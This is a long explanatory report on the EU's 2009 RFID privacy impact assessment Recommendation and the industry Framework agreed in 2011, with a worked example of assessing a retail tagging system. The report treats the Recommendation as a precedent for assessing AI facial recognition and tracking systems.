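# The EU's 2009 RFID Privacy Impact Assessment as a Precedent for Assessing AI Identification and Tracking Systems

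## What are RFID tags, and what does it mean to assess a tracking system before use?

Radio frequency identification (RFID) identifies objects, animals and people by radio. An RFID tag is a small chip with an antenna that sends its stored number, and sometimes other data, to a nearby radio reader. By the mid-2000s, many car keys, building passes and transport tickets contained tags, and several large retailers had asked manufacturers to put them on goods. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked in its *Commission Recommendation of 12 May 2009* ("the Recommendation") that whoever runs an RFID system assess its effect on privacy and give the assessment to an authority at least six weeks before launch.

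Cameras and AI software can now identify or follow people who carry no tag. Lawmakers have turned to the same remedy, an assessment before use. The RFID assessment can help show whether making operators study harm in advance prevents any of it, because it was an early attempt to apply this remedy to a tracking technology across Europe and enough time has passed to see the results.

### How a tag lets someone follow its carrier

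A reader sends out a radio signal. Most cheap tags are passive, meaning they have no battery and use power from the reader's signal to send back their number. The reader passes the number to a computer, which looks it up in a database and can record the sighting. A passive tag can be activated decades after its manufacture, according to the *Working document on data protection issues related to RFID technology* (2005) from the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of EU data protection authorities until 2018.

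Unlike a barcode, the number on an RFID tag can identify a single item. In an example from *RFID Security and Privacy* (Juels, 2005), every 100-gram bar of a given chocolate carries the same barcode, but a tag can give each bar its own serial number. NIST's *Special Publication 800-98*, a US government guide to securing RFID systems, lists four fields in the Electronic Product Code, the usual format in retail: a header for the type of code, a number for the organisation (often the manufacturer), a number for the class of product and a serial number for the item. Tags of this kind hold little else. The item's history is stored in a database, and the number is used to look it up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2008), who advises the EU institutions on privacy, therefore wanted the tag, the reader, the network and the databases examined together.

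Suppose a woman buys a winter coat with an RFID tag in the label, and the shop leaves the tag working. Three weeks later she walks into a different shop, which has a reader at the door. The reader picks up the tag's number, and the shop's computer stores it with the date and time. Nobody there knows who she is. When she comes back on Saturday in the same coat, the reader picks up the same number, and the shop now has two visits on file, along with the numbers of any other tagged things she had with her. If she ever pays by card, the shop can link her name to everything in the file.

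The Working Party described nearly this case in 2005, with a "Person Z" whose watch supplied the number. It concluded that the shop was processing personal data, and so fell under data protection law, even though the shop never learned the man's name. Replacing the product code with a random number would not have protected Person Z because, as Juels explained, tracking requires only that the number stay the same. If the number also identifies the product, a stranger with a reader could learn what medicines someone is carrying or what size of clothes they wear, which Juels called clandestine inventorying. A travel card is even more revealing, since people carry it daily and it may hold identifying details and a list of recent journeys. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that someone who placed readers at well-chosen spots could reconstruct cardholders' movements.

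Tags can be read only from a limited distance. NIST put the operating range of the common retail tags at up to 3 metres and that of contactless smart cards at roughly 7 to 15 centimetres. An illicit reader with more power can reach further, and Juels cited an estimate of 50 centimetres for cards. Clothing lets the signal through, but the human body, being mostly water, absorbs much of it at the frequencies that retail tags use. Juels remarked that wearing a sweater may therefore be the best defence against someone scanning its tag. He also thought in 2005 that secret tracking was of limited concern for the time being, because readers were scarce and tags on individual products were probably years away. The example of the coat at the shop door was therefore a forecast, and much of the early argument was about whether to regulate on the basis of a forecast.

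### What people feared in the mid-2000s

Consumer and digital rights groups protested against RFID tags while retailers were still planning or testing them. *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries* (Roberti, 2003) reported that an American consumer group, CASPIAN, called for a boycott of Benetton in March 2003 after learning that the company planned to track its clothing with tags. Benetton disavowed the plan, and Juels noted that misconceptions about it had contributed to the campaign. The following year, about 40 people demonstrated in Rheinberg, Germany, where the retailer Metro had been testing tags under the price labels of cream cheese, shampoo and razor blades. Metro said it would replace 10,000 customer cards that contained tags, according to *German revolt against RFID*, an article archived by FoeBuD, the digital rights group behind the protest.

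The Article 29 Working Party invited comments on its 2005 paper and received replies from 34 individuals and organisations, which it summarised in *Results of the Public Consultation on Article 29 Working Document 105* (2005). Most businesses thought that existing law was adequate and that self-regulation could fill any gaps. Most universities, think tanks and individuals wanted further guidance, and some wanted new rules. Several respondents denied that cases like Person Z involved personal data, and respondents repeatedly complained that the paper's examples were unrealistic.

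The Commission then ran a public online questionnaire from July to September 2006, which drew 2,190 responses. The European Commission's *Results of the Public Online Consultation on Future Radio Frequency Identification Technology* (2007) reports that only 15% of those who answered the question on remedies (305 of 2,014 people) chose self-regulation. They could choose more than one option, and far more of them chose technical means of disabling tags (70%), consumer education (67%) or legislation on RFID (55%). The Commission also reported that 66% wanted data protection law updated to cover RFID, but that figure is less reliable because it apparently comes from an open question that only 1,244 people answered.

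Two-thirds of those who replied on supermarket tags wanted them deactivated automatically at the till. About 74% were concerned about employers using tags to monitor staff, and 51% said that whoever introduces an RFID system should carry out a risk assessment first. People wrote of "excessive surveillance" and "a big brother society" in the free-text comments. But opinion on the technology itself was almost evenly split, with 41% seeing great potential for improving people's lives and 44% not seeing it.

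These percentages are not a reliable measure of European public opinion. The respondents selected themselves, 43% of them were in Germany and 24% in France, and 92% of those who stated their sex were men. The consultation is better evidence that people who already knew about RFID and cared enough to fill in a long form did not want to leave privacy to the industry.

The European Commission's *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) in Europe* (2007), the policy paper that accompanied the results, acknowledged fears that people's movements would be tracked and their behaviour profiled in public places and at work. But the commissioner in charge, Viviane Reding, did not want a new law. "I have no regulation. We must not over-regulate RFID," she told reporters in March 2007, according to RFID Journal's *EC Floats Plan to Facilitate RFID Usage*.

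### Recommendation, directive, regulation

The EU can act through several kinds of legal instrument, and they differ in whom they bind.

A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass a law first, and any company or public body it covers must comply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024 are both regulations.

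A directive requires EU member states to achieve a result, but each state writes its own law to do so. Details can therefore vary between countries, and a private company generally has no obligations under a directive until the national law exists. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which was in force throughout the RFID debate, worked this way, and so does the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which covers how police handle personal data.

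A recommendation has no binding force, so nobody can be fined simply for ignoring one. But the EU's Court of Justice held in the 1989 *Grimaldi* case that national courts must take recommendations into account, for instance when one helps to interpret a national law.

The 2009 RFID text belonged to this last kind, and the European Commission addressed it to the member states rather than the companies concerned. The member states "should ensure" that operators (those who decide the purposes and means of an RFID application) carried out assessments. A government could decline to act, and unless it made the assessment compulsory, an operator could decline too. The 1995 directive still bound anyone who processed personal data, with or without a tag, so it mattered a great deal whether the number in a coat counts as personal data. If it does not, a shop that skipped the assessment and kept the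 file might have broken no data protection rule.

### What an impact assessment is

An impact assessment is a study of what a planned project would do to people or their surroundings, made early enough to change the plan. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines the environmental version as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating the effects of a development "prior to major decisions being taken and commitments made". A privacy impact assessment (PIA) does this for privacy. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, argues that a PIA must look ahead, consider the interests of the people affected as well as the sponsor's, go beyond what the law requires, and look for solutions as well as problems. It must also engage senior managers, so a checklist completed by junior staff does not qualify.

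The shop with a reader at its door shows how assessment before use differs from other ways of controlling a technology. Before installing the reader, the shop would work out whose tags it would pick up, how long the numbers would stay on file, who might misuse them, and whether a weaker reader or a shorter log would work as well. Under a permit system, the shop would have to wait for an authority's approval. A ban would forbid the reader in every shop, however careful. An audit would check whether the shop was following the rules once the reader was running. A product test would establish whether the reader picks up tags at the stated distance and how often it misses one. The test results would be much the same in a warehouse as in a pharmacy, although the consequences for privacy would be very different.

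An assessment includes no power to refuse a project unless a legislature adds one. This distinguishes it from a permit, with which people most easily confuse it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires federal agencies to report on environmental effects before they act but does not require a particular outcome, as the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review* explains. An agency may find serious damage, record it and go ahead. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* quotes the US Supreme Court's May 2025 description of the Act as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

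Clarke traced the privacy impact assessment back to the environmental impact statements that American law has required since 1970, and to "technology assessment", which an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. People soon grew cynical about the environmental statements, because a developer could satisfy the law with a document that glossed over the damage. Reformers therefore shifted attention from the statement to the process, with publication, public consultation and review. The earliest use of the term "privacy impact assessment" that Clarke could find was in a local ordinance from Berkeley, California, included in a 1973 book, but the practice spread only from the mid-1990s. Clarke suggested that either the public was forcing large organisations to give up some of their power, or the organisations had learned that unpopular systems fail and were managing a business risk.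 An operator concerned with business risk has more reason to assess a system that might cause a scandal than one that nobody will notice.

Such assessments have spread, but it is less certain how well they work. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of their use in practice, only four of them quantitative, and concluded that there was still too little evidence of how widely they are used or what effect they have. The review included data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which EU law now requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

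### The AI systems in question

Facial recognition software converts the image of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with sets made from other images. In live facial recognition, a camera scans people as they pass and the software checks each face within moments against a watchlist, the stored faces the operator is looking for. If a face matches, police can stop the person on the spot. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes a still from a security camera or a phone and searches a database for the same face, perhaps years after the event. Investigators can therefore identify people in footage that nobody thought worth watching at the time. EU law treats both as remote biometric identification when they identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database.

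Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plate into text and store it with the time and place, often checking it against a list of wanted vehicles. They identify the car rather than its driver, but the vehicle register links the plate to the car's keeper. Of these systems, they are the most similar to the tagged coat because both rely on a fixed number that points to a database record.

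Other software follows a person from one camera to the next by clothing, build or gait (manner of walking), and may never produce a name. A red jacket may be useful for only an afternoon, while a gait may stay recognisable for much longer. The operator learns that the person who entered by the north door at ten was on the platform at a quarter past, which is roughly what the shop learned about Person Z.

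In 2009, the European Commission defined monitoring as detecting, observing, copying or recording "the location, movement, activities or state of an individual". The Commission was writing about radio tags, but all of these camera systems can be used for monitoring in that sense.

Whether assessment can govern AI identification and tracking systems depends on two questions. The first is whether operators will assess a system when no law requires it, and the second is whether a completed assessment protects anyone. RFID is mainly evidence on the first. If few RFID operators carried out assessments, that would tell us little about the second. Evidence on that has to come from facial recognition, which police forces and other bodies in Europe have had to assess by law.

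## What did the 2009 Recommendation ask for, and how was its assessment method agreed?

In its Recommendation of May 2009, the European Commission asked EU member states to ensure that industry drafted a common assessment method with civil society groups and submitted it to the Article 29 Working Party within 12 months. Once the Working Party, a group of data protection regulators, had approved the method, each operator would apply it to its own system. The regulators refused to approve the method once, and agreement took almost two years. When industry and the regulators signed, they still disagreed about whether a tag's number is personal data when nobody knows the name of the person carrying it.

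### What operators were to do

The European Commission asked operators to assess an RFID system's effects on privacy and personal data before deploying it, including whether anyone could use it to monitor an individual. Operators could vary the depth of the assessment with the risk. The Commission also asked them to put safeguards in place, name someone to keep those safeguards under review, and make the assessment available to the competent authority (in practice the national data protection authority) at least six weeks before deployment. The Commission did not specify what the authority should do in those six weeks. The authority did not have to reply, and it had no power under the Recommendation to delay deployment.

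These provisions applied more widely than data protection law because they covered every RFID application, whether or not it handled personal data. A company could not avoid the assessment by arguing that its tags held no information about people.

The public would see only a summary of the assessment, in a short information policy that operators were to publish for each system. The policy would also give the operator's name and address, the system's purpose, the data it processed, whether it tracked the location of tags, and advice on reducing any likely privacy risks. Operators would use a common European sign to tell people that RFID readers were present and whom to contact, and shops would use a sign to mark products that contained tags.

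### Deactivation at the till, and the exception

Under the Recommendation, shops that used tags were also to remove or deactivate them at the till, immediately and free of charge, unless the customer knew about the information policy and agreed to keep them working. Customers were to be able to check that a tag no longer worked, and were to keep all their legal rights against the shop and the manufacturer after a tag was removed or deactivated. This arrangement is called an "opt-in" because tags keep working only if the customer agrees, whereas under an "opt-out" they keep working until the customer objects.

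Under an exception in Point 12 of the Recommendation, a shop could leave tags live if its privacy assessment concluded that they did not represent "a likely threat to privacy or the protection of personal data". It then only had to offer customers a free and easy way to deactivate the tags, immediately or later. The shop's own assessment could therefore change the rule from opt-in to opt-out. The shop that sold the winter coat would decide whether a working tag in the label posed such a threat to the woman who wore it, and no authority had to agree.

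The result of the shop's assessment also affected its costs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2009), a staff study of the policy rather than of any RFID system, put the cost of equipping and integrating a deactivation device at €5,000 to €7,000 per checkout, or €100,000 to €140,000 for a supermarket with 20 checkouts. If the supermarket's own assessment found no likely threat, it could instead use a single deactivation booth near the exit.

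Industry and consumer groups both noticed the exception immediately. In RFID Journal's *European Commission Issues RFID Privacy Recommendations* (2009), Marisa Jimenez of EPCglobal, the industry body behind the Electronic Product Code, said that the text seemed to make deactivation compulsory but gave retailers a great deal of flexibility. Emilie Barrau of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, accepted that reading but said that "a privacy impact assessment is not a way to avoid opt-ins." She warned that the assessment had to be thorough and that someone had to review it, but the Recommendation did not ensure such a review.

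A second gap was that the deactivation rule did not apply to shops that sold tagged goods without using the tags themselves, such as a corner shop selling shampoo tagged for use in the supplier's own warehouse. The supplier was to determine in its assessment whether the tags were a likely threat to the eventual buyer. If they were, the supplier had a general duty to take protective measures, but the Commission did not say who should deactivate the tags. Its staff had considered making the last user of the tag in the supply chain responsible, but doubted that this was feasible.

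### Why "required" is the wrong word

Many people wrote about the Recommendation as if it were law. The International Association of Privacy Professionals published an article titled *Europe RFID applications require prior privacy impact assessment* (2010). The companies that drafted the method wrote that the Commission had "established a requirement". Even the European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2009) says that member states "will be required" to report what they have done.

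The Recommendation uses "should" in all these places and did not bind member states or operators. It asked member states to tell the Commission by May 2011 what action they had taken. Only the Commission made a firm promise, which was to report by May 2012 on how well the Recommendation was working and how it affected operators and consumers.

The deactivation rule may have had more legal force than the rest of the Recommendation, because the European Data Protection Supervisor had argued in December 2007 that the 1995 Data Protection Directive already made opt-in a legal obligation in most situations. If so, a shop that left tags working without consent might be breaking existing law, whatever the status of the Recommendation. This argument holds only if the shop was processing personal data, which retailers denied.

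### Why the Commission did not propose a law

The Commission considered legislation as well as a recommendation. In June 2007 it set up an expert group, with members from industry, civil society, standards bodies and data protection authorities, which debated both options. The Commission consulted on a draft recommendation between February and April 2008. Interested citizens made up 37% of the 637 respondents, down from 70% for its 2006 questionnaire.

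In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared three options: doing nothing, issuing a recommendation backed by industry codes and information campaigns, and proposing a directive on RFID. Officials rejected doing nothing mainly because national governments might then adopt conflicting rules. If one country required deactivation and another banned tags from retail products, a manufacturer would have to make different versions of the same item.

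The directive scored highest on legal certainty and consumer trust because it would have come with sanctions. But the European Parliament and the Council would have had to approve it, and member states would then have needed several years to write it into national law. Officials feared that the rules would be out of date by then, and that they would slow the spread of RFID in Europe, which already lagged behind the United States and parts of Asia. The recommendation was cheaper for public authorities, quicker, and easier to change. The Commission's stated aims included promoting RFID as well as protecting privacy, which counted against any option that might delay the technology's spread.

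The choice depended heavily on the assumption that about as many companies would follow a recommendation as would obey a directive. Officials thought this reasonable because the proposal had wide support and the Commission could hold legislation in reserve as a "stick". They also pointed to EPCglobal's voluntary guidelines, and to campaigns against Benetton, Gillette and Tesco that had halted RFID trials and so given retailers a commercial reason to take care. This was weak evidence, because a boycott can influence a famous brand but is less likely to worry a company whose customers have never heard of its tags. A 2005 survey that the officials cited found that only 18% of European respondents had heard of RFID. The officials listed low compliance as a risk, and planned to monitor what happened and consider binding rules if the Recommendation failed.

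After settling on a recommendation, officials considered what it should say about assessment. They rejected doing nothing, arguing that companies tend to deal with risks to themselves and leave their customers to bear the others. They also considered certification, in which an outside body would check each system against privacy and security criteria. This would have answered the objection that operators were assessing their own systems. But officials expected certification to cost more than self-assessment, and the certification services did not yet exist, so they decided only to encourage it.

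In September 2008, the European Commission's Impact Assessment Board (2008), an internal body that checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, reviewed a draft of the one for the Recommendation. It asked officials to quantify the administrative burden of the privacy assessments, audits, written information and labels or, if they could not, to say when they would be able to. It also asked them to explain why they preferred a recommendation to some other form of guidance.

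The officials replied in the final version that the data did not exist. They borrowed figures from environmental impact assessments, which usually cost less than 0.5% of a project's budget but ranged from €80,000 to more than €1.5 million for very large projects. They wrote that a privacy assessment would certainly cost less, perhaps as little as €50 for a simple system, but that they could not estimate an upper limit. They promised to collect real figures once operators had started.

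Costs also determined the rule for shops. Officials compared requiring opt-in only where existing law demanded it, requiring it for every tag, and requiring it with some flexibility. They wrote that opt-in for every tag was the best option on benefits alone, and that they would have preferred it if every checkout could deactivate tags cheaply and smoothly. Retailers said that such a rule would wipe out the savings from tagging individual products and that they would freeze their plans. The officials found these cost claims "hard to verify given the lack of transparency", but the claims were still a major reason for choosing flexibility, and hence for the exception in point 12.

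### Who wrote the method

The Commission organised five meetings of an informal working group in the year after the Recommendation. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, was one of the few civil society members. Its *Industry proposed RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework* (2010) reports that most members came from industry, some from European standards bodies and "a very limited number" from civil society. Industry wrote the text, and the others could comment on the current draft after three of the five meetings.

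EDRi proposed basing the method on the structured risk analysis that computer security specialists already used, but the drafters did not do so. Industry representatives sent their final draft to the Working Party on 31 March 2010, within the 12-month deadline. The other members of the group received a copy on 26 April, one day before the Commission published it, and EDRi found significant changes from the last version it had seen. Civil society could comment on the method but had no say over the final wording. This account comes from EDRi, a dissatisfied participant, but its sequence of events is precise.

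In the preface to the industry draft, *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2010), the drafters wrote that an assessment "should not impose a burden that would limit European competitiveness or innovation". They also warned that too many reports on harmless supply-chain systems might leave data protection authorities with too little time for the systems that did affect privacy. That was a fair concern, especially for authorities with small staffs. But the drafters' main answer was to vary the amount of detail, so that "mere checklists" might be enough for systems with low privacy implications.

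The draft sorted systems into four levels, from 0 to 3. A system at level 0 used tags that people would not carry and had no connection with personal data, so it needed no report. At level 1, people would carry the tags, but the drafters considered that the system processed no personal data as long as it did not link the tags to any. Systems at levels 2 and 3 processed personal data, and at level 3 the data was on the tag itself. Each report would end by declaring whether the system was ready for deployment.

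On deactivation, the drafters wrote only that any method of removing or disabling tags should be free of charge, "immediately or at a later stage", depending on what the assessment found. They left out the rule that a shop should deactivate tags unless the customer consents. A retailer who read the draft without the Recommendation could have mistaken this exception for the general rule.

### The refusal of July 2010

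The Working Party declined to endorse the draft on 13 July 2010, in its Opinion 5/2010. EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2010) sets out the three objections:

- No part of the draft explicitly obliged operators to identify the privacy risks of their systems. Without a list of risks, nobody could judge whether the safeguards were adequate.
- The drafters asked whether the operator's own system would monitor people's location, but not whether strangers might read the tags once people had carried them elsewhere.
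- The draft did not reflect the principle that shops should deactivate tags at the till by default, unless an assessment found no likely threat.

Together, these gaps would have let a shop file a complete report that described its passwords, retention periods and complaints address in detail but left out the possibility that another shop might recognise a customer from the tag in the coat the first shop had sold her. The drafters had called the assessment a risk tool, but IAPP's *Working party approves self-regulatory proposal* (2011) reports that the Working Party found only "scattered references" to risk assessment in the draft.

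The EU's network and information security agency (ENISA) reached a similar conclusion that month, after the Commission asked for its comments. ENISA (2010) called the draft "a very good starting point" but found that it did not follow any tested method of risk assessment. The drafters asked operators to describe their controls before establishing what they were protecting and from whom, and to classify a system before analysing it. They also concentrated on the contents of the report at the expense of the work needed to produce it.

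Two of ENISA's other criticisms apply to almost any assessment done before a system is used, and one of them concerned timing. The drafters asked for the assessment "before the deployment" in one passage and at an early stage of design in another, and ENISA thought the difference crucial. An operator who starts too early knows too little about the system, but changes are expensive once it has been built. The six-week deadline did not solve this problem, because a system six weeks from launch is usually close to finished.

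ENISA also disliked the choice between "ready" and "not ready". It argued that a real analysis usually produces a list of risks, ways to reduce them, and some remaining risks that the operator has decided to accept. ENISA wanted the report to state those accepted risks so that the authority could see them. It recommended basing the method on an established standard, such as the international one for managing information security risks, and on the experience of countries that already used privacy impact assessments.

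### Endorsement and signature

Industry rewrote the draft over the next six months and submitted the new version, the Framework, on 12 January 2011. The Working Party endorsed it on 11 February. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011), operators now had to identify risks and judge their likelihood and severity before choosing controls, then document any remaining risk. They also had to consult stakeholders and consider what might happen to tags outside their own premises. The regulators had obtained most of what they asked for in July.

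The Article 29 Working Party wanted the Framework to take effect within six months and thought experience would probably lead to adjustments, notably in the line between a "full scale" and a "small scale" assessment. It suggested that the Commission postpone the report it had promised for May 2012, or supplement it later, so that the evaluation came three years after the endorsement. In May 2012, the Commission would have been evaluating a method that operators had barely begun to use.

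The signing took place at the Commission's headquarters in Brussels on 6 April 2011. *Hart umkämpfte Selbstverpflichtung zum Datenschutz bei RFID* (2011) ("Hard-fought voluntary commitment to data protection in RFID"), a press release from the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU), lists nine signatories. Three came from public bodies: Neelie Kroes, the commissioner for digital policy; Jacob Kohnstamm, chair of the Working Party; and Udo Helmbrecht, head of ENISA. The other six represented industry. Nobody signed for civil society, although EDRi and the consumer organisation ANEC attended.

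Deutsche Post DHL was the only individual company among the six industry signatories. The rest were trade associations and GS1, the standards organisation to which EPCglobal belonged. Metro, Carrefour, Volkswagen and Procter & Gamble had representatives present but are not listed as signatories. The press release called the Framework a voluntary commitment by industry, but an association's signature did not by itself oblige any shop to carry out an assessment.

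The Framework's two editors were Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna university, and Marisa Jimenez, who worked for GS1 until November 2010 and had welcomed the flexibility of the deactivation rule in 2009. Industry was negotiating with the regulators, but Spiekermann said that it had also taken a great deal of discussion to reconcile the completely different views of European and American companies on data protection.

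Kroes called the event historic because industry had agreed on a voluntary data protection procedure for the first time. She defended the voluntary approach by arguing that technology moves faster than legislation, according to RFID Journal's *European Commission Issues Framework for Measuring and Mitigating RFID’s Privacy Impact* (2011). The critics of the first draft were also satisfied with the method. EDRi wrote in *RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework formally adopted* (2011) that the framework now followed a proper risk methodology and gave operators a sound basis for assessment, but that industry still had to use it.

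### Is the number personal data if nobody knows the name?

The 1995 directive defined personal data as any information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. A person could be identifiable indirectly, for example through an identification number. The test for this covered all the means that the data's controller "or any other person" was reasonably likely to use to identify them. Companies and regulators disagreed about how this definition applied to the number on an RFID tag in a coat.

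The companies saw the number as information about a product. It identified the manufacturer and the individual coat, but not the buyer. Miguel Lopera, the head of GS1, said at the signing ceremony that his organisation had designed its applications "so that no personal data is actually present on a tag", RFID Journal reported. If a shop kept no record of who had bought which coat, it could not link the number to a name.

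In both of its opinions on the Framework, the Working Party repeated the position it had taken in 2005 about the man with the tagged watch. It held that a unique number on a tag that someone carries is personal data, even if nobody knows the person's name. The wording of the directive supports this view well, since it mentions identification numbers and covers means of identification beyond the controller's own.

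The companies' case is strongest for a shop that has no reader at the door and no purchase records, because it learns nothing about anyone after the sale. The regulators answered that other people might learn something. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, explained that a shop came under data protection law if it let a customer leave with a live tag, because a third party might illegally use the tag's number to recognise and track the wearer. The shop therefore had to assess that risk, and could leave the tag on only if the risk was low enough.

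Jisc thought that a risk-based approach fitted the rules on keeping data secure but was hard to reconcile with the rules on sending personal data out of Europe, which seemed to be absolute. If the number in a coat's RFID tag is always personal data, it is unclear what the shop's position would be when a customer wears the coat on a flight to New York. The European Data Protection Supervisor had suggested a more graduated analysis that considered how personal an item was, how much it moved about and how long it lasted. A watch scores high on all three, unlike a chocolate wrapper. This analysis helps to measure the risk but does not settle whether the law applies.

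In its 2009 impact assessment, the European Commission conceded that deciding whether an RFID system processed personal data "could be quite challenging", and named this as one of the main causes of legal uncertainty. National interpretations of "personal data" also differed. The Commission had considered legal action against the United Kingdom after an English court read the term narrowly in the *Durant* case of 2003.

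The Framework left the disagreement in place. If people carried a system's tags but the operator did not link those tags to personal data, the Framework's decision tree put the system at level 1, which required only a small-scale assessment. The Article 29 Working Party called this ambiguous and said that most such systems belonged at level 2, which required a full assessment. It endorsed the Framework anyway, apparently because every system with tags that people carried would now need some kind of assessment. An operator could therefore follow the Framework and still contradict the regulators' reading of the law. The Working Party could not impose that reading because it was an advisory body.

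The practical effect was visible within weeks. At a conference in Budapest in May 2011, Christian Plenge of Metro, the German retailer, said that the company left tags working after the sale and deactivated them on request. EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2011) reports that when EDRi's representative asked whether Metro had decided to ignore the Recommendation, Plenge answered that it was following it. Metro had carried out an assessment, found no likely threat to privacy, and so qualified for the exception. Its website stated that its tags stored no personal information about consumers.

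EDRi objected that Metro had reached this result using a definition of personal data that the Working Party had rejected twice. Metro might have found the risk low even under the regulators' definition, since few strangers had readers in 2011, but it did not make that argument publicly. Plenge also said customers had asked for deactivation only once, when a data protection group toured a shop. He presented this as a fact about demand, while EDRi attributed it to customers not knowing there was anything to ask for. EDRi called on the data protection authorities to check which definition operators were using, and to publish how many assessments they received and from which countries and industries.

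## How does an RFID privacy impact assessment work, step by step?

An operator that follows the Framework first decides whether its system needs an assessment and how detailed it should be. It then describes the system, lists and rates the risks, chooses controls (safeguards) and records whether the system may go ahead. The operator makes all of these decisions itself.

Suppose the shop that sold the winter coat belongs to a chain of 60 clothing shops. Every garment's label contains a tag with a unique serial number. The chain has readers in its stockrooms to count stock, at its tills to record sales and at its doors to catch thieves. It wants to leave the tags working after the sale so that customers can return clothes without a receipt. Its loyalty card scheme keeps customers' names and purchases in a separate database.

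### How detailed an assessment?

The decision tree in the *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* comes down to three questions:

1. Does the system process personal data, or link tags to it? If it does, go to question 3.
2. Are people likely to carry the tags? If not, the system is at level 0 and needs no assessment. If they are, it is at level 1 and needs a small-scale assessment.
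3. Is there personal data on the tag itself? If not, the system is at level 2. If there is, it is at level 3. Both levels need a full-scale assessment.

A warehouse that tags only its own pallets is at level 0. A bus company is at level 2 if the number on its travel card leads to a customer's account, and at level 3 if the card also stores the customer's name. A small-scale assessment has the same steps as a full one, but the operator goes into less detail and needs simpler controls. Even an operator at level 0 must write down its reasoning and show it to the data protection authority on request.

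The clothing chain answers no to question 1, because its tags hold only product numbers and it does not store those numbers with customers' names. People will carry the tags, so the chain is at level 1. The Article 29 Working Party, however, considers the coat's number itself personal data, which would change the answer to yes and put the chain at level 2. Read strictly, this view would even put it at level 3, because the number is on the tag. The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters less, because both require a full assessment.

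The loyalty scheme is another reason to answer yes. In *A systematic methodology for privacy impact assessments*, Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel (2014) advise a retailer to include its loyalty programme when it assesses a tagged inventory, because the retailer could link the two with reasonable effort. (Spiekermann-Hoff co-edited the Framework as Sarah Spiekermann.) On this view, the chain should consider what its databases could reveal if combined, even if it has no plans to combine them.

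ENISA wanted only a yes or no at this stage, but the drafters kept the four levels. This saves operators of harmless systems a lot of work, but it also requires the clothing chain to answer the most disputed legal question about RFID before it has examined anything.

### Describing the system and finding its risks

In step 1, the operator describes the system's purpose, equipment and radio frequencies, the people it affects, the data it processes and how long it keeps that data. The operator also lists transfers of data within the company, to others and out of Europe. The drafters recommended diagrams of data flows. They also advised operators to start well before they settled the system's design, so that they could build protections into it.

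It can be hard to decide where the system ends. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel tested their own version of the method in workshops with six industry experts, who had difficulty agreeing on the boundary. The best solution they found was to follow the personal data and end the system where the data stopped moving. That does not help the clothing chain, which believes that its tags hold no personal data. Its diagram might end at the shop door, although the tag in the coat can still be read in the street.

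In step 2, the operator looks for anything that could prevent it from meeting nine privacy targets, which the drafters took from the 1995 Data Protection Directive:

| Target | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Data quality | Collect as little as possible, for a stated purpose, and keep it accurate |
| Lawful processing | Have consent, a contract, a legal duty or another legal basis |
| Lawful processing of sensitive data | Have explicit consent or a special legal basis |
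| Information | Tell people in good time that it is collecting their data |
| Access | Let people see, correct, erase and block their data |
| Objection | Stop processing a person's data if they object, and be open about automated decisions |
| Security | Keep out unauthorised users, log what happens to the data and prevent losses |
| Notification | Notify the authority of the processing, check compliance beforehand and keep records |
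| Retention | Keep data for the shortest time that the purpose or the law allows |

The Framework also lists 15 example risks. Four concern using too much data: having no clear purpose, collecting more than the purpose needs, combining data unnecessarily and keeping it too long. Six concern people's knowledge and choices, such as having their tags read secretly, getting incomplete information and having no way to object. Three are security failures, such as leaving a former trainee with a card that still opens doors. The remaining two are processing data without a legal basis and uncontrolled reading of tags to profile or track people.

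One example applies to the chain's plan for returns. If a shop refuses to take back goods whose tags no longer work, a customer who agrees to keep a tag live does so under threat of a disadvantage, so the consent is not valid. The chain would therefore also have to let customers return the coat with a receipt if its tag no longer works.

Most of the listed risks come from the operator's own conduct. Even in the example of uncontrolled tracking, a retailer, rather than a stranger, reads every tag within range. The drafters also described the goal of step 2 as finding threats to "personal data", so a chain at level 1 would be looking for threats to data it says it does not have. They partly made up for this by telling operators to consider possible misuse outside their own systems, particularly if tags keep working once people own them.

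### Rating two risks

The operator next rates each risk low, medium or high, based on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The framework does not define these ratings or explain how to combine likelihood with harm.

Another shop, or a stranger with a reader, might recognise the woman by the number in her coat. The chain rates this risk low. It thinks recognition is unlikely because few others have readers, and it expects little harm because a reader would show only that the same coat had come back. The Framework would also allow a medium rating. A consumer group might choose that rating, arguing that she will wear the coat for five winters, that readers may become common in that time, and that a violent former partner could use the number too.

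The chain could also link the coat to her loyalty card. Its door readers can pick up the tag whenever she returns. If she then shows her card at the till, the chain gets her name and the coat's number at almost the same time. It could use these to build a dated record of her visits, under her name, without new equipment. The chain rates this risk high because it could happen easily and the record would be revealing.

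### Choosing controls

In step 3, the operator matches controls to the risks and explains how they will reduce each risk to an acceptable level. Controls can be technical, like encryption, or organisational, like a staff rule. Some prevent misuse and others detect it. The Framework groups its examples under five headings, which the clothing chain could apply as follows:

- **Governing practices:** set a date for deleting door readings and a policy on tags from other shops.
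- **Individual access and control:** explain why the chain reads tags and how customers can object.
- **System protection:** limit who can see the stock and loyalty databases and prevent staff from linking them.
- **Tag protection:** put a password on the tag, encrypt its contents or deactivate it.
- **Accountability:** publish an information policy, put up signs near the readers and name someone who handles complaints.

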